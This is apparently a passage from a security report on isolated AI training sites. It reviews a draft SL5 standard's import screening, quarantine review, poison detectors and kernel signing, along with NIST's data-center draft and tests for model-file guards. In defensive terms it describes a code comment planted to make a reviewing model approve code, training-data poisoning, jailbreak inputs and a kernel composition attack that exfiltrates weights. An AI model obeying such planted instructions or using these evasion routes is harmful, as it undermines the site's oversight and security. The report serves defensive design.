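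A site could probably transfer a complete copy of PyPI through a 10-gigabit link in a day or two, but it would be a poor mirror because it would include every malicious package on the registry. With a smaller, approved collection, researchers will sometimes find a package missing. They then have to request it through a person or a separately controlled export and wait for the checks. Importing a large set of common packages in advance would make this less frequent.

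Web searches are harder to replace. The site can import a snapshot of several billion pages and build its own search engine over them. This is enough to teach a model to find and compare information, and because the pages don't change, researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. The snapshot has the same drawbacks as any frozen corpus.

A snapshot of a website can't accept an order, log a user in or respond to a message. Developers can build imitation websites for some of these tasks, but the model may learn the imitations' quirks. If training depends on an outside company's model to grade answers, developers can often import an open-weight model to use instead. Feedback from real users has to arrive in batches, perhaps a day or a week late.

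Some work will still need a live connection. The NCSC advises against using a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with software on the trusted side that processes untrusted content and coordinates the traffic. It calls this an "anti-pattern" because the diodes no longer prevent a two-way exchange. A developer that wants to train a model on the live web should do so outside the isolated site, with a model whose weights it can accept losing.

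## How a draft AI security standard uses guard controls

Guo and Tomlinson note the lack of standards specifically for AI data center security. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to supply some. It adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to sites that develop the most capable models.

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND described in 2024. A site at this level should be able to withstand a state operation that has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, is part of a US non-profit. The task force wants US AI labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

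The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and contains 43 controls. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was last updated on 4 June and also contains 43. Both cover only measures that a site has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so they haven't necessarily rejected a control that this version leaves out.

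### Filling in the catalogue's blanks

Each control in the catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, has a code. AC-4, for example, is in the access control family and governs where information may travel within and between systems. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, an addition that an organisation can select separately. According to NIST's notes on AC-4, enhancements 3 to 32 mainly serve cross-domain solutions, and ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. The SL5 draft selects AC-4 and two of these enhancements, AC-4(9) and AC-4(15).

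Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill. AC-4(15), for example, requires a system to examine data crossing between security domains for "unsanctioned information" and block it, but lets the organisation decide what counts. An older version of the control, reproduced in Tenable's *DETECTION OF UNSANCTIONED INFORMATION*, gives as examples malicious code and "dirty words", which are the word list of a traditional message guard.

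Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with adversarial content, which covers poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts (inputs written to make a model ignore its safety rules) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them). The control's wording is unchanged, but a guard has no list of poisoned content to check against, as it can have for code names.

### Staging and screening

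The draft describes a site with two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within that network, the inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly, including the training systems.

Under AC-4, all external data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Data may move to the internal systems only after it passes automated screening, and anything that fails goes into quarantine. The transfer mechanism has to prevent anyone from bypassing the screening, but the draft doesn't specify whether it should be a data diode, a disk or something else.

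Screening applies to any data a model might take as input. The draft lists training and evaluation data, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio, video and structured data. Code is on the list partly because sites increasingly use language models to review it. An attacker could add a comment to a source file with instructions for the reviewing model to approve the code, and an ordinary malware scanner would probably not flag it.

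The site has to screen every supported type of data, whatever its intended use. A team therefore needs an audio detector before it can import audio for the first time. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how a site should track what it has processed when it adds a new type.

Training data also has to cross the inner boundary to reach a weight enclave. The draft doesn't specify a separate content check there, so someone inside the SL5 Network could alter a corpus after it passed screening. The site could prevent this by signing the corpus manifest in the staging area and having the enclave check every file against it.

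### Human review of quarantined data

AC-4(9) requires human review when a detector flags data, gives an inconclusive result or fails with an error. Including errors is sound because attackers can crash a scanner on purpose, as the tests of pickle scanners showed.

The draft is inconsistent about how much data people should review. According to its overview, data stays in staging until it completes "automated detection and human review", which suggests that a person looks at everything. The control itself applies human review only to quarantined data, and the site may review all of it or a sample large enough to test the detector. Reviewing just the quarantined data is the only practical option for a large corpus, and even that could take years of work if the detector flags one document in a thousand.

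A site that reviews only a sample of its quarantined data still has to decide what to do with the rest. The draft requires a human review before anyone clears or rejects quarantined data, and AC-4 forbids the transfer of data that fails screening. The safest reading is that unreviewed data stays outside. A site can do without unreviewed web pages, but it may need to review every flagged file in a model release.

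A sample from quarantine also measures only false alarms. If reviewers examine 1,000 flagged documents and find that 990 are harmless, they learn that most flags are wrong, but they learn nothing about the poisoned documents that the detector missed, because those aren't in quarantine. To estimate the miss rate, the site could add 1,000 poisoned documents of its own to the incoming data and count how many get through. That would test the detector only against attacks the site knows how to write, and a state attacker may use others.

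### Treating poison as malicious code

The draft also puts adversarial content under SI-3, the catalogue's control for malicious code. A site should therefore manage its poison detectors much as it manages antivirus software. It has to scan external files on arrival and stored files at intervals, update the detectors, send alerts and deal with false alarms.

This works well for routine operations because many organisations already have procedures for distributing detection rules and investigating alerts, which a site can reuse. On an isolated network, each detector update is also an import and has to go through the checks for code.

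The comparison between malware and poisoned data is weaker when it comes to recovery. An administrator can often remove malware by deleting it or restoring the machine, but a model trained on poisoned data may need retraining from scratch.

Thiergart and colleagues also want the site to keep samples of detected attacks for analysis and to record which detector version screened which data. When detectors improve significantly, the site can then identify the data that needs another scan. A record for one corpus file could look like this, with invented values:

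```
file:      sha256:71be...
detector:  text-screen 3.2
threshold: 0.80
scanned:   2026-09-14
flagged:   41 of 50,000 documents
```

If version 4.0 catches a new kind of attack, the site can search for every file whose latest scan used an earlier version. Saving each document's score would also let it apply a stricter threshold without running the detector again. These records are easy to keep and are useful even if today's detector is poor. To make full use of them, the site should link them to its training records. The draft doesn't ask for this, but Guo and Tomlinson call for a chain of custody that follows data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights.

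### The draft's rules for code

The rules for code depend on where it will run. Under CM-7(5), a weight enclave runs only software that the site has tested, approved and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. In the rest of the SL5 Network, unreviewed experiments can run in confined environments with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend these environments for automated AI research, in which a protected model writes the experiments.

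SI-7(15) requires the accelerator itself to verify a signature on all code before running it, including the compiled kernels that operating-system launch controls usually miss. This would stop a training job from compiling a new kernel and running it immediately, unless a trusted service could check and sign it.

Signing each kernel isn't enough. Suppose one approved kernel copies a block of memory and another sends a block to the host computer. An attacker who controlled the host could use the first to copy the model's weights and the second to send out the copy. The draft calls this a composition attack. It suggests that the chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the site could allow only larger, combined kernels that it has verified both separately and together.

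Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the main processor to verify code, and the security claims for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. Chip designers need to know such requirements years before production, so it makes sense to include them in an early draft.

### The guard controls it leaves out

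The draft's two flow enhancements cover human review and the detection of bad content. Most of the methods that work without recognising an attack are in other enhancements. The table shows how some of them would apply to AI imports.

| Enhancement | Guard practice | Use on an AI import |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(5), embedded data types | Limit how deeply files can be nested | Refuse a PDF inside a ZIP archive inside a WARC record if the tools can't open all three |
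| AC-4(7), one-way flow | Use a data diode or similar mechanism | Bring in a corpus without opening a return path |
| AC-4(12), data type identifiers | Establish the file type before choosing checks | Recognise a pickle file with a safetensors name |
| AC-4(13), decomposition | Split a delivery into parts with separate checks | Check weights, configuration and Python files differently |
| AC-4(20), approved solutions | Use products and configurations that an authority has approved | Require approval of the guard before a flow goes live |
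| AC-4(24), internal normalized format | Rebuild data in a simple form | Convert a pickle checkpoint to safetensors |
| AC-4(27), independent filters | Check each data type in more than one way | Use two pickle scanners with separate parsers |
| AC-4(28), linear filter pipelines | Pass data through filters in a fixed order | Stop a document from reaching the high side without its range check |

NIST lists most of these guard controls in its catalogue, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Cybersecurity Control Standards* include the one-way flow control among the earlier entries. AC-4(5), in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, gives a practical rule that prohibits nesting archives more deeply than the inspection tools can handle. Cloudaware's *AC-4(28) Information Flow Enforcement* shows that the pipeline control requires access controls as well as a fixed order of filters. Each filter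 should be able to read only the previous filter's output, so that a faulty program can't send data around the next check.

Surprisingly, the draft doesn't require independent content filters, although it applies the same idea to encryption. It requires two network encryptors from different suppliers on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Content filters can have flaws too, though buying two products may not help if both use the same parser, as the known public pickle scanners do.

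Short lead times explain some of the omissions. A programmer can write a strict safetensors verifier fairly quickly, and a site can add a text converter to its staging area shortly before opening. Lead times are a less convincing reason to omit one-way hardware and approved guards, because a site may have to design its network around them and submit them for outside evaluation.

A later version could add some of these controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on US requirements for classified systems, including CNSSI 1253, the instruction for selecting controls on national security systems. A presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, lists a separate cross-domain solutions overlay to that instruction, dated February 2023. The SL5 draft doesn't mention this overlay. Selecting it explicitly would avoid the need to write new guard rules.

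Approval would still be difficult for a private company. Military networks have a formal process for authorising and connecting cross-domain solutions. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and they don't describe a similar approval for each import flow.

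Another SL5 proposal, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), recommends one-way hardware (data diodes), strict partitioning and mathematically verified protocols for sites that run finished models. RAND considers such sites feasible with proven technology but accepts limited connectivity and fixed software in the design. Fixed software is less practical at a training site, because researchers keep changing the code and need new data.

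### What screening achieves if detection fails

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They list this as one of their three main open questions and require organisations to invest in research on it. SL5 is meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, so the screening rule can't currently achieve its purpose against poisoning.

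The draft also requires detectors to resist attempts to bypass them. No site could meet a literal reading of that requirement today, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to test or certify a detector's robustness. An assessor could confirm that a site has a detector, uses it on all incoming data and keeps records, but would have no agreed way to decide whether the detector is good enough.

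The staging area is still worth building. All external data passes through this one controlled place, where the site can also verify formats, convert files and compare hashes. These checks work against capable attackers when the attack needs a malformed file or an altered package. Adding a staging area later may be expensive, but a site can replace a weak detector whenever a better one appears.

Screening also stops careless attackers and gives the site samples to study. A skilled attacker can test poisoned data against similar detectors, although they may not know the site's thresholds or private rules. These benefits are hard to measure, and they don't justify treating data as clean because it passed screening. The site's records should name the tests a file passed rather than give it a general label such as "safe".

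The catalogue's notes on SI-3 recommend other controls, including trusted procurement and monitoring, for malicious code that scanners can't detect. The equivalents for training data are careful choice of sources, provenance records and limits on what a trained model can do. Thiergart and colleagues compare external data to hardware components, since both can carry an attack from a supplier. They recommend lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers for hardware, but they don't ask for a list of approved data sources.

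Trials may provide practical evidence. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's contributors, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading AI labs. A trial could import a corpus containing known poisoned data and measure how much of that data gets through, how much clean data the site loses and how many hours the reviewers spend.

### NIST's draft on AI data centers

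NIST's own draft, SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, gives much less guidance on checking imports. It compares AI data centers with the high-performance computing systems that scientists use, identifies threats and offers basic recommendations. NIST published it in July 2026 and took public comments until 25 September.

Guo and Tomlinson recognise that attackers can poison third-party datasets and models, which developers rely on because training data is scarce and training a model is expensive. They also cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, in which a malicious dependency called torchtriton reached users.

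In the draft standard, external data enters through a data transfer node, a gateway that moves data quickly between outside storage and the site's internal storage. The draft calls for monitoring and logging at this node, and suggests that high-security sites could limit the transfer rate in both directions. Limiting outgoing data can prevent the rapid theft of a large model, but limiting incoming data does little against poisoning, since the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fit in about 2 megabytes.

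The draft's section on solutions has no rule for screening imported datasets or models. It recommends keeping histories of data and model versions, strict access control and human approval of critical actions. Its main example of an action that needs approval is releasing a model into production, which happens after any poisoned data has already affected the model. The draft also discusses automatic checks on prompts, but these are meant for a running AI service and don't cover training data.

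The gap may reflect the draft's limited scope. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave supply chains, personnel and physical security to related work. They also describe a broader range of sites than the SL5 draft does, including commercial data centers with many customers and live data feeds. Not all of these sites can adopt a physically separate staging area. The data transfer node would be a natural place for a guard, but an operator would have to add the content checks from elsewhere.

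Other standards may fill some of the space between the two drafts. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. The SL3 standard has six times as many controls as the SL5 draft, despite covering a lower security level, which suggests roughly how much a complete SL5 standard would have to add. NIST (2026) scheduled the SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from its own AI centre for the same workshop session, so the groups can at least compare their approaches.

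NIST is also preparing overlays for more ordinary uses of AI. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes assuming that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate baseline in place. That may suit a company adapting a model for business forecasts, but that baseline requires far less protection than SL5.

### Commercial guards for model files

Some vendors claim that their guards can pass safetensors and GGUF files, but nobody appears to have published an independent test. A buyer should also ask what "pass" means. A guard might carry the file unchanged after an antivirus scan, check only the signature at the front, or calculate the position and size of every tensor. A vendor could truthfully list the format as supported in all three cases, but only the third method would stop most malformed files.

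A certificate for the guard may not cover a filter that the vendor later added for model files, so the buyer needs to know which version the evaluators tested, with which filters and file types.

A useful test could start with known flaws. For safetensors, the testers could append data after the last tensor, repeat a tensor name, and use dimensions that overflow a 64-bit counter. For GGUF, they could set the alignment to 2,147,483,648, the value that broke the llama.cpp parser. The guard should reject all of these files without crashing. The testers should also include large, valid releases from several publishers to check that the guard accepts every file in them.

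The results should list missed attacks, false alarms and files without a verdict separately, along with the inspection time for a full-sized model. Testers could add a model with a known backdoor in its weights. A format verifier should pass it, but the test would show buyers whether a vendor's claim of "safe" models covers more than the file format.
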